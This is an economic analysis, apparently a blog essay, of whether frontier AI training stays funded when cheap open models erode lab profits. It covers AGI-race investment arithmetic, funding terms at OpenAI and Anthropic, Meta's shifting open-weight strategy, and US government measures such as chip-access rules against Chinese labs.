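Suppose a training run costs $20 billion, the prize is worth $5 trillion, and open models reduce the profit from selling the resulting model from $15 billion to $5 billion. If the run raises the lab's chance of winning the prize by 0.2 percentage points, that added chance is worth $10 billion. The run's total value then falls from $25 billion to $15 billion, so the lab cancels a run it would otherwise have funded. If the run raises the chance by 0.4 points, the added chance is worth $20 billion. The total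 value then falls from $35 billion to $25 billion, which still exceeds the cost, so the lab goes ahead.

In this example, the fall in profit changes the decision only if the run adds between 0.1 and 0.3 points. A bigger prize narrows that range.

| Value of the prize | Added chance needed when profit is $15 billion | Added chance needed when profit is $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 1 point | 3 points |
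| $5 trillion | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| $50 trillion | 0.01 points | 0.03 points |

Two investors who agree on every figure in a lab's accounts can reach opposite decisions because one thinks the training run adds 0.2 points and the other thinks it adds 0.4. Nobody can measure a difference this small, so neither can prove the other wrong.

Looking at one run at a time also makes the bet seem cheaper than it is, because if this run doesn't produce AGI, the lab will have to pay for later ones too. If costs keep growing at Epoch AI's estimate of 2.4-fold a year, the $20 billion run and the next four annual runs will together cost about $1.1 trillion. If sales cover three quarters of that, as they did in the example before profits fell, the five runs together must add about 5.6 percentage points to the chance of winning $5 trillion. If sales cover only a quarter, they must add about 17 points.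 The lab could stop early if results were disappointing, which improves the bet somewhat. Still, a funder who expects AGI to take many runs has more reason to care about ordinary profits than one who thinks the next run could produce it.

### What the leaders say

In 2024 Sam Altman said at Stanford University that he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year on the way to AGI, as long as it could pay its bills. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was a greater risk. Masayoshi Son, the founder of SoftBank, has told his shareholders that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence.

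Dario Amodei's public statements fit the idea of a race less well. In September 2026 he wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models (Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). A company that cared only about reaching AGI first would not normally ask for that. But Anthropic had said in June that it would support a pause if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). If every lab slows down equally, each keeps roughly the same chance of winning, and the prize is more likely to survive. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. On the day the company listed, Amodei went further and promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, whatever the business pressure (Hindustan Times'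 *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

All four men run companies that benefit when investors expect an enormous payoff. Altman published his vision of an economy after AGI on the same day in June that OpenAI announced it had confidentially applied to list, according to InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* (2026). The terms of the investments are better evidence of what investors wanted, because investors lose money when they get the terms wrong.

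### What the funding terms promise

OpenAI once warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. People who accepted those terms were not insisting on early profits. The investment could still make financial sense, since a 1% chance of reaching the cap was enough to break even on average.

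Microsoft invested $13.8 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Its early investment is hard to explain as a bet on owning AGI, because its original licence excluded AGI and it would have lost access to OpenAI's most valuable technology if OpenAI had succeeded. It had more immediate uses for OpenAI's existing models, which it could sell through its cloud service and put in its office software. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft obtained rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including models built after AGI, so by then it evidently thought those rights were worth bargaining for.

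Although Son spoke of destiny, SoftBank also bargained over terms. In 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could cut the total to $20 billion if the company didn't restructure by the end of the year. The restructuring removed the limit on returns and made OpenAI a more ordinary company for shareholders to own. By 2026, OpenAI was giving prospective investors a document that resembled a prospectus and listed conventional business risks, including its reliance on Microsoft for much of its financing and computing (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*).

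Some unusual terms remain. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the company's board through a special share. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) adds that when directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. These rules allow the companies to give up profit, but they aren't evidence that shareholders want that.

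The prospectuses of 2026 describe very large potential gains from AI. Anthropic cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and thinks this is probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. SpaceX claims a potential AI market of $26.5 trillion, mostly in business software (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026)). Oman Observer explains that a market figure like this is the most revenue a company could earn if it captured the entire market, not a forecast.

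Neither figure represents a reward for reaching AGI first. SpaceX's is an estimate of what customers might spend, so it would shrink if open models did the same work for a tenth of the price. An investor attracted by that market has the same reason to worry about cheap models as one who looks only at this year's profits, though the worry is about a later date.

Anthropic also offers its investors something closer to the AGI bet, since Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI". But investors who bought shares at $83 could expect a fair return from ordinary sales without counting on AGI. Morningstar, which values companies mainly by forecasting their cash flow, estimated that a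 share was worth $92, according to The Tech Portal. That forecast surely assumes that Anthropic's models will keep improving.

### Whether competitors could copy AGI too

If open models match each advance within months, they may match AGI just as quickly. Suppose AGI earns its owner $1 trillion a year until someone else has it. A five-year lead is then worth the $5 trillion in the example, but a six-month lead is worth only $500 billion. With the shorter lead, a run that raises the chance of winning by 0.4 percentage points gains $2 billion in expected value from that increase. Even if the profit from selling the model is still $15 billion, the total is $17 billion, so the lab cancels a run that costs $20 billion, which it would have funded in both earlier cases.

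The reply therefore depends on the same lag that determines whether an ordinary model pays for itself. An investor can't assume that competitors will copy every model up to AGI but not AGI itself, unless something about AGI makes it harder to copy.

AI that speeds up its maker's own research is the most plausible candidate. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of open developers, and both normally make a month's progress each month. The lab's AI then doubles the lab's research speed. Six months later, the open developers reach the level the lab had when it sped up, but the lab has since made twelve months' worth of progress. If the open developers' speed now doubles too, they make the same progress in six months. They are still six months behind in time, but the gap in capability has doubled.

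Faster research can therefore make a short lead more valuable without making it longer. The lead grows only if followers don't get the same speed-up. If open developers kept working at the old speed, after two years they would be 30 months of ordinary progress behind. That could happen if the lab kept the model that does its research private, so that nobody could distil it, or if open developers lacked the chips to use their own models for research. The lab might also use a short lead to gain something lasting, such as control of scarce chips or profitable businesses.

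In an amendment to its prospectus, quoted in 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic says the next generation of models may soon cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. No existing model has crossed it, and Anthropic admits that it failed to notice an earlier large increase in its research speed at the time. The article adds that sceptics might read the passage as advertising, since a prospectus is also meant to sell shares.

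The evidence so far doesn't suggest that this produces a lasting lead. Claude already makes most of the contributions to Anthropic's code, yet open models still trail by only a few months. TechCentral.ie observes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed on top for long. Anthropic also intends to keep people in control of how its frontier models are developed, and acknowledges that its safety measures could slow it down compared with less careful rivals. It claims that it will lose to competitors if it fails to automate its research, which implies that they could automate theirs too. In that case, every lab would need faster research to keep up, and none would gain a permanent advantage from it.

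If AGI spread quickly, some of the gains would go to the owners of the machines that run it. Semafor reports that the most capable version of Kimi K3 already needs a cluster of Nvidia chips that costs several million dollars. A chip maker can therefore bet on AGI without depending much on which lab builds it or how soon others copy it.

### Believers who need other people's money

Altman's remark at Stanford was conditional on OpenAI being able to pay its bills. Even a founder who would train the next model at any profit margin has to raise the money, often from people who think AGI is less likely or less valuable than the founder does.

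Suppose a founder thinks the $20 billion run adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of winning $5 trillion, but outside investors think it adds only 0.15, which they value at $7.5 billion. Before open models reduce the run's profits, these investors value it at $22.5 billion and might pay for all of it. Afterwards they value it at $12.5 billion. The founder values it at $25 billion, which is more than it costs, and still wants to go ahead. But even if the founder offered the investors everything the run earned, they would pay no more than $12.5 billion, and the lab would have to find the other $7.5 billion itself.

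Founders with voting control can overrule other shareholders, but they can't make them buy more shares. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects four of the company's seven directors, so other shareholders can't force the company to cut spending on research. Zuckerberg has similar control of Meta through special shares. Shareholders' freedom to refuse to buy more matters most to a company that will soon need to sell shares.

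SpaceX shows how quickly that can happen. In 2025 its satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, but its AI business lost $6.4 billion. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that the company's cash then fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate it would have run out in less than six months. Elon Musk's enthusiasm for AI was not enough to fund this spending, and in June the company raised $85.7 billion from the stock market.

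Anthropic is in less immediate danger. The cash it held after its listing would cover more than three years of purchases and leases at the rate due over the next twelve months, even with no revenue. At least $417 billion of its long-term commitments are firm, though it could still cancel many of the others. But the company warns that slower growth could strain its finances and increase the risk of default (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

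OpenAI, which raised only half of what it wanted in the autumn, faces this limit sooner. It is waiting to see how the market receives other listings before listing its own shares, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. By then it will be seeking money from investors who have already bought many AI shares. PitchBook (2026) estimated that SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI could together seek $180–365 billion, more than all American listings raised in 2021. SpaceX and Anthropic have already raised at least $167 billion. Investors may also want more evidence of results. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investor quoted by Moran, thinks the market is moving away from "investment in compute at any cost" and will judge companies by what they achieve with their computing.

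The reply fits founders such as Altman and Musk fairly well, as it does investors such as Son who share their beliefs and own enough of the company to benefit if they are right. It also fits some chip makers, whose profits don't depend on one lab staying ahead. It fits ordinary shareholders only partly. They would share in the gains, but many bought for the growth in sales, and a venture fund must eventually sell to a buyer who may also be looking for sales growth.

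This reasoning doesn't apply to lenders, who get no share of the prize. In the example, a 0.4-point chance of $5 trillion is worth $20 billion to shareholders. Suppose instead that a bank lends the lab the $20 billion and can recover only the $5 billion profit if the lab doesn't win. If the lab wins, the bank recovers another $15 billion, and a 0.4-point chance of that is worth $60 million, before interest. The bank would therefore refuse the loan unless the lab could repay it from sales or some other business. Labs depend heavily on data centres that other companies build with borrowed money, so lower profits from selling models could limit the labs' computing power even if their founders and shareholders were still willing to bet on AGI.

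## Meta and other firms that gain when models are cheap

A company that sells something people use alongside AI models may want those models to be as cheap as possible. It may pay to develop a model and then give it away. If companies like this fund frontier training, premise 3 could be false even if nobody is betting on AGI.

### Why a company would give a model away

Joel Spolsky, who ran a software company, described the strategy in his 2002 blog post *Strategy Letter V*. A product's complements are the things people usually buy with it, as drivers buy petrol for their cars. When complements get cheaper, demand for the product rises, so Spolsky concluded that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements". Microsoft did this in the 1980s by licensing its operating system to IBM's competitors as well as to IBM. PC makers competed until they had almost no margin, so people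 bought more PCs and Microsoft sold more copies of its system.

Suppose customers pay 10 cents for each AI task, with 6 cents going to the lab that sells the model and 4 cents to a supplier of computing, whose own costs are 2 cents. If customers buy 100 billion tasks a year, the supplier makes $2 billion in profit. A free model would cut the price of a task to 4 cents. If customers then bought three times as many tasks, the supplier's profit would rise to $6 billion, so it could spend up to $4 billion a year developing the free model without earning less than before. The lab would lose $6 billion of annual revenue.

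Predatory pricing would hurt that lab in much the same way but works differently. A firm that does this sells below cost until its rivals leave the market, then raises prices to recover its losses. The computing supplier in the example profits immediately and doesn't need the lab to leave. It also can't raise the price of the free model later, because anyone with a copy can keep using it, though the supplier can keep the next version closed.

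Outsiders can't always tell the two strategies apart. When Meta set a low price for its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg complained that other labs' pricing had "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can subsidize its models with advertising revenue. Meta could also raise the price later, since it had not published the model's weights. But OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.6 Luna cost less to run, so a low price alone is poor evidence of predation.

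The strategy works only if the company has something else that rivals can't easily copy. Gwern's *Laws of Tech* describes it as dominating one layer of a technology while encouraging fierce competition in the layers above or below. Spolsky thought Sun had failed to do this. Sun gave away software to help sell its computers, but it also helped commoditize those computers by promoting Java, which let the same program run on any maker's machine.

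Spolsky also thought that hardware companies would find it very hard to commoditize software, because people dislike switching even to a free program. He could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell without trouble, but one unfamiliar keyboard shortcut put him off a free web browser. In *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era*, Rickard thinks cloud computing has reversed this, so that hardware now commoditizes software. His view seems plausible for AI models, which developers can swap easily, but less so for applications that employees use every day.

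### Meta's open releases

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps. It released its first Llama model in February 2023 and published the weights of later versions too. Mark Zuckerberg explained why in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. After years of building apps under Apple's rules, he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed model. He also expected outside developers to improve Llama and make it cheaper to run. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs, because suppliers had standardized on them.

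Zuckerberg also argued that publishing a model openly would undercut a closed lab's revenue and its ability to pay for research, but that publishing Llama didn't do this to Meta because Meta didn't sell access to models. Dean Ball's argument two years later included the same point about closed labs. According to Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg's public-spirited reasons included keeping power out of the hands of a small number of companies. CJR reported a more practical motive, which was that Meta had no cloud business and needed companies such as Amazon and Google to host Llama.

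Cheap models could also help Meta sell advertising. TechTarget's *With Llama 4, Meta ups stakes in open model race* describes small and medium-sized businesses adapting Llama for marketing and selling on Meta's apps. Meta gained more from having many of these businesses as customers than it could have gained by charging them for the model.

| Year | Meta's capex | Main language models |
|---|---|---|
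| 2024 | $39.2 billion | Llama 3 (open) |
| 2025 | $72.2 billion | Llama 4 (open) |
| 2026 | $135–145 billion planned | Muse Spark (closed in April, open version in October), Muse Glimmer (open), Muse Wonder (closed) |

Early in 2025, Zuckerberg planned to spend up to $65 billion that year, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. Meta spent $72 billion, despite DeepSeek's R1. In April it released Llama 4, which TechTarget described as partly a response to DeepSeek. Meta had barely any model revenue to lose to R1, though R1 could still embarrass its researchers.

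### The turn to closed models

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark and kept the weights private. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold, because at first it was available only in Meta's own products and to selected partners. Meta later began selling access to Muse models through its developer platform.

Meta partly returned to open releases in August. It published Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a laptop and was distilled from Meta's closed Muse Spark. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. In an essay released the same day, Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on foreign open models and asked the US government to make it easier for American ones to compete.

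In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which it called its first frontier model, and kept it closed. Three days later it published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark. Businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Meta once they take in more than $20 million a year, a condition Moonshot also sets for Kimi K3, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*.

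Patience thinks Meta makes no money directly from either October model. Meta hopes to earn some through Muse, an AI agent it launched in September that people use mostly for shopping. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that Muse will be free for most people. Businesses will pay fees on purchases made through it, and users who want the most advanced models will need a subscription. The revenue is highly uncertain. One Deutsche Bank analyst estimated between $2.4 billion and $36 billion for 2030, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*.

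Even an advertising company might want to charge for its best model if the model costs enough to train. Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter, according to PPC Land, or about $237 billion a year at that rate. A model that raised this by 1% would bring in about $2.4 billion in a year, enough to cover a $2 billion training run even if anyone could download the model. Covering a $20 billion run would take an increase of more than 8%. Subscriptions and shopping fees could make up a shortfall, but they would be harder to collect if a competitor could build an equally good agent on Meta's free model.

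Safety may also have been a reason for the change. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. But safety is unlikely to be the whole reason Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April. The model trailed its rivals in coding and agentic work, according to *Life After Llama*, and Meta published a version of it in October. It may have seemed less risky by then, since stronger models were widely available.

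Meta's standing relative to its competitors probably mattered as well. Nolan suggests that the return to open models in August may have been an attempt to regain momentum after Meta's models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that it also gave the company a political argument for government support. Meta loses little revenue by giving away a model that few people would pay for. This explanation fits October, when Meta withheld its best model and published a weaker one, but not April, when it withheld a model that was already behind.

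Chinese open models may also have weakened Meta's original reason for publishing Llama. Cheap models complement Meta's advertising business, and advertisers who want one can now use Qwen or Kimi, so Meta gets much of the benefit without paying to train its own.

Nobody outside Meta can tell how much each of these motives mattered. The October releases are more consistent than the April release with a wish to earn a return on the most expensive training, because by October Meta had a frontier model and a product it could use to charge for that model.

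### What Meta's spending shows

Meta's capital spending nearly doubled in 2025 and should nearly double again in 2026. Advertising paid for most of this spending, even as Meta gave some models away and other companies released better ones. This counts against premise 3 for companies whose profits come from something other than models.

Meta's spending on data centres is weaker evidence that it would keep paying for frontier training. In its third-quarter 2026 results, Meta told investors that its AI investments were already increasing advertising revenue through better recommendations and greater engagement. It also said it could divide its computing capacity among model training, the core business and new products. Meta would therefore have good reason to build data centres even if it never trained another frontier model.

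Advertising no longer covers all of Meta's capital spending either. In the third quarter, Meta's operations brought in $32.8 billion of cash, but its capital spending was $34.9 billion. It can cover that gap for a long time, since it held $82.5 billion in cash and securities. Its board also approved a new class of non-voting shares, partly to raise capital for AI. The price investors will pay for these shares depends partly on the revenue they expect from Muse. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, expects the AI businesses to start adding revenue in 2027, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*.

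### Nvidia, Microsoft and Alibaba

Companies that sell chips or computing power gain more directly than Meta when models are cheap, because every model needs hardware. Newcomer's *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI* quotes the investor Bill Gurley as saying that "anyone not at the model layer wants this to happen".

Nvidia has good reason to support both open and closed models. It publishes its own open models, called Nemotron, and has invested in Poolside, a start-up that recently refocused on open models. But it is also a large investor in OpenAI, and closed labs buy or rent huge numbers of its chips for training. If open models made those labs train less, Nvidia would gain overall only if other customers made up for the lost chip sales.

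A computing supplier's market share affects whether it would pay for a frontier model and give it away. Suppose a free model costs $6 billion to train and raises the whole industry's profit on computing by $10 billion. A company that earns 80% of those profits would gain $8 billion and could pay for the training alone, while one that earns 30% would gain only $3 billion and would do better to wait for someone else to pay. A dominant chip maker therefore has more reason to fund such a model than any single cloud company does.

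Microsoft's interests are more mixed. It rents out computing and sells office software with AI built in, so cheaper models raise demand for its computing and cut the cost of providing its software. But it owns a large stake in OpenAI and receives a share of OpenAI's revenue. Patience reports that Microsoft recently took two steps that would lower its costs whichever labs succeed: it announced a new inference chip, due in 2027, and released its own small model for routing requests. Both make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI, and the chip also makes it less dependent on Nvidia.

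Alibaba fits Spolsky's strategy better, because it rents out computing power and publishes the Qwen models that run on it. A business that starts with a free Qwen model may later rent Alibaba's servers. Chinese state policy gives Alibaba other reasons to publish. But it did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model when it came out in 2025, and sold access instead. Like Meta, Alibaba has given away many models while trying to earn money directly from the most expensive ones.

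### The open-weights letter

Eight days after Kimi K3 was announced, a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and more than 270 companies and organizations had signed by 3 August, according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*.

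The signatories wanted businesses to save frontier models for the hardest problems, as some already do. They also claimed that competition from open models encourages innovation, which is roughly the opposite of Ball's view. But they didn't explain who would pay for frontier training if prices kept falling.

Many of the signatories would profit from what they proposed. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, while Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent them out, so more open models and more public money for computing would bring them customers. Truthout objects that open weights make customers less dependent on a particular lab but leave them dependent on the few companies that own the infrastructure. Other signatories have different interests. Uber and DoorDash buy AI, Mozilla has long supported open software, and Interconnects publishes Nathan Lambert's writing. A financial interest doesn't make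 the signatories' argument wrong, but it does make their number weaker evidence for it.

Anthropic, which has no cloud or advertising business that would benefit from cheap models, did not sign the letter. OpenAI did, but the letter didn't commit any signatory to publishing a model.

The signatories' position on distillation could matter more to closed labs than their general support for openness. They called distillation a legitimate and widely used technique, and they wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying instead of sweeping restrictions. If those measures did little to prevent unlawful copying, closed labs' leads would stay short.

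### Who would choose the research

The machine-learning researcher Andreas Kirsch has pointed out that if model sales stopped paying for research, the companies that sell computing would decide which research gets funded. They might keep advancing frontier AI, but in a direction that suits them.

A chip maker's interest in efficiency depends on how customers respond. Suppose researchers halve the computing that each task needs. If customers then buy 50% more tasks, total demand for computing falls by a quarter, and the chip maker would rather not have paid for the research. If they buy two and a half times as many, demand rises by a quarter. A lab that pays for its own computing benefits in both cases. Safety research could also lose support, because careful evaluations add little to chip sales. Chip makers do have some reason to support it, since a serious accident could reduce demand for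 all AI.

But suppliers don't all want the same research. Microsoft pays for the computing behind its own AI products, so it wants each request to cost less even where a company that only sold chips would not. Chip and cloud companies also already have a lot of influence, because they supply much of the labs' outside funding. Kirsch's concern is most serious if one company dominates the supply of computing. But a dominant supplier is also the most likely to fund a free frontier model alone, because it would keep most of the resulting profit.

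## Governments as funders and protectors of frontier AI

A government that wants the most capable AI for its own security or power doesn't need to earn the money back from customers. If open models drove private investors away, governments could keep frontier training going, either by funding it directly or by protecting the returns of the companies that already pay for it. They would have to want the lead in AI, be able to afford it, and act before the labs had cut back.

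### What governments want

The White House opened its AI action plan of July 2025 by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. That November, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to build AI systems for scientific research, a project he compared in urgency to the Manhattan Project. In China, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership in April 2025 to mobilise resources nationwide for self-reliance in AI.

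Governments can try to lead in AI by spreading the use of their technology, not only by owning the best model. The American plan also encouraged open-weight models, because a country gains influence when the rest of the world builds on its technology. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach over 70% penetration by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. China could meet those targets with models that trail the frontier by several months.

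One of jessicata's readers argued that open models can strengthen governments' motives to compete in AI while weakening companies' motives. A government that thinks it is hopelessly behind may stop competing and spend its money on protecting itself from other countries' AI. If its researchers nearly catch up by studying a published model, competing looks worthwhile again. jessicata replied that the same applies to a company that has fallen behind. The reader answered that the open model also makes a company's next model less profitable, which matters much less to a government. A government might also believe that the first country to get far enough ahead will win every later economic and military contest, whereas a company's revenue grows gradually with its lead.

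Suppose a government values winning the AI race at $5 trillion and a national programme costs $100 billion. If the country is two years behind, the programme adds one percentage point to its chance of winning, worth $50 billion, so the government doesn't go ahead. If an open model cuts the gap to six months, the same programme might add four points, worth $200 billion.

This argument fits 2026 less well than 2024, because Chinese companies now publish the strongest open models. Kimi K3 helps other Chinese labs, but it brings countries without a leading lab closest to the frontier, and few of those countries have the chips for a frontier training run. K3 may have had more effect on the United States, the current leader, where senior officials were threatening sanctions within a week of the model's announcement.

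### What governments could afford

The US government has recently requested roughly $3 billion a year for AI research outside defence. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, though most of that was for drones and other vehicles. The four largest technology companies planned to spend over 40 times these two sums combined on capital investment in 2026.

The Chinese state pays for a much larger share of its country's AI capital spending, but the total is smaller. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that this spending would reach $84–98 billion that year, with the government supplying up to $56 billion. Even $98 billion was less than a quarter of what the four American companies spent.

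A government could spend more on AI than it does now if it thought national security depended on the technology. The usual comparisons are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme. The table uses the Congressional Research Service's 2009 estimates of each programme's cost in its peak year and assumes that US national output is about $32 trillion in 2026.

| Spending | Share of US output | Amount at 2026 output |
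|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | about $130 billion |
| Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | about $130 billion |
| OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, at the third-quarter rate | 0.14% | $44 billion |
| Planned capex of the four largest companies | 2.3% | $720–740 billion |

A government could not easily replace all of that capital spending, but it wouldn't have to, since much of the money goes on data centres for paying customers. A programme on the scale of Apollo could cover OpenAI's losses almost three times over.

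A government might not be able to fund frontier training runs for long. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, a $20 billion training run becomes a $48 billion run after one year, $115 billion after two and $276 billion after three. An Apollo-sized budget would pay for one such run after two years but not after three. NASA's budget also peaked in 1966, three years before the first moon landing, even though Apollo was popular and had a clear goal.

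Chips may limit China more than money does. The consultant Paul Triolo thinks China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use its processors. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

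### Protection instead of payment

The US government has paid frontier labs mainly as a customer. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, a small sum for companies that now earn billions of dollars a quarter. In 2026, after K3, the government's most important steps were attempts to hold back Chinese competitors.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of creating K3 through large-scale distillation of Fable, using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Stout. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions were possible. Moonshot has said that K3's gains came from changes in the model's architecture, not from distillation. Four months later, officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration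 weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

The labs themselves did more about distillation. In September Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation campaigns, and it described measures to block them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that such safeguards were part of the reason Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. That account comes from an unnamed source, but if distillation had been helping Z.ai, better safeguards would likely cause a delay.

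The government's strongest measure came on 16 November, when the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. Chinese developers had been renting computing power in countries where Nvidia could legally sell chips that it couldn't sell to China. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, suppliers now need a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is roughly the computing power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Some operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

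Moonshot rents most of its training capacity abroad, so the rule could hurt it badly. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that if it lost all overseas computing, the usual six months between major releases could become twelve or more, and Kimi K4 might slip to mid-2027. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, expects blocking distillation to slow updates to existing models fairly soon, because it affects the later stages of training. He expects limits on computing to take longer to have an effect, because they mainly affect the long initial training that a new flagship needs.

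Longer gaps between open-weight releases would give closed labs more time to earn back their costs. Suppose each new Kimi model is four months behind the frontier at release and falls another month behind each month until the next one. Moonshot's best model is then seven months behind on average with six months between releases, and ten months behind with twelve. In the earlier example of a $10 billion model, lengthening the lag from four months to six was worth $2.4 billion to the lab over a year. A licensing rule that had this effect would help the lab as much as a subsidy of that size, at very little cost to the government's budget.

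The benefit will be smaller if other open developers fill the gap. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Moonshot is also looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chip makers. Export controls can also strengthen a rival in the long run. Stout cites a study that found American controls introduced in 2007 reduced the targeted imports at first but led the affected Chinese companies and their suppliers to spend more on research and file more patents.

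### Discouraging customers

The US government has also considered discouraging American companies from using Chinese models, as Ball had predicted in July. By November, the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Reuters called this a "name and shame" campaign, and it wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support. Separately, two congressional committee chairs have opened an investigation and written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

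Warnings had not visibly reduced demand for Chinese models by then. The three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese, and a US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Many customers also want the models to stay available. Newcomer reported that after K3's release, more than 200 start-ups and investors formed an association, which wrote to the administration to oppose a ban.

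A ban would also face legal obstacles. Stout explains that putting Moonshot on the Commerce Department's Entity List would restrict what American companies could sell to it but wouldn't stop them from downloading its models. Freely published software generally falls outside export controls, and the law that gives the president emergency economic powers exempts informational materials.

A charge on the use of Chinese models would be a milder form of protection. Trade law allows a duty on a foreign company's products if the company sells them below cost (dumping) and damages a domestic industry. Stout thinks a dumping case against free models would be nearly self-defeating, because a lab that gives away its weights can't later raise prices to recover its losses. His objection is weaker than it looks, because recovery of losses is a test for predatory pricing, while a dumping case depends on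 underpricing and injury.

The charge would have to fall on companies that sell access to the model, since a download has no price. A 20% charge would raise K3's average cost per task from $0.94 to about $1.13, above the $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It would do little to help Anthropic's Fable compete with DeepSeek's V4, which costs far less per token. It also wouldn't affect American open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron or Meta's Muse Glimmer. To protect closed labs from all open models, the government would have to act against Nvidia and Meta too.

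A ban on Chinese models would also protect American labs only at home. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares such a ban to the heavy American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It blames the tariffs for higher prices and less innovation in the United States, while Chinese cars gained ground elsewhere. A closed lab with many foreign customers could likewise maintain its American prices but lose business abroad.

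### How reliably governments act

The November rule came months after the House of Representatives passed a bill against remote access in January and K3 came out in July, so it doesn't show that Washington will respond quickly when the labs are in trouble. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the rule's timing was due to a scandal over the ties between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China.

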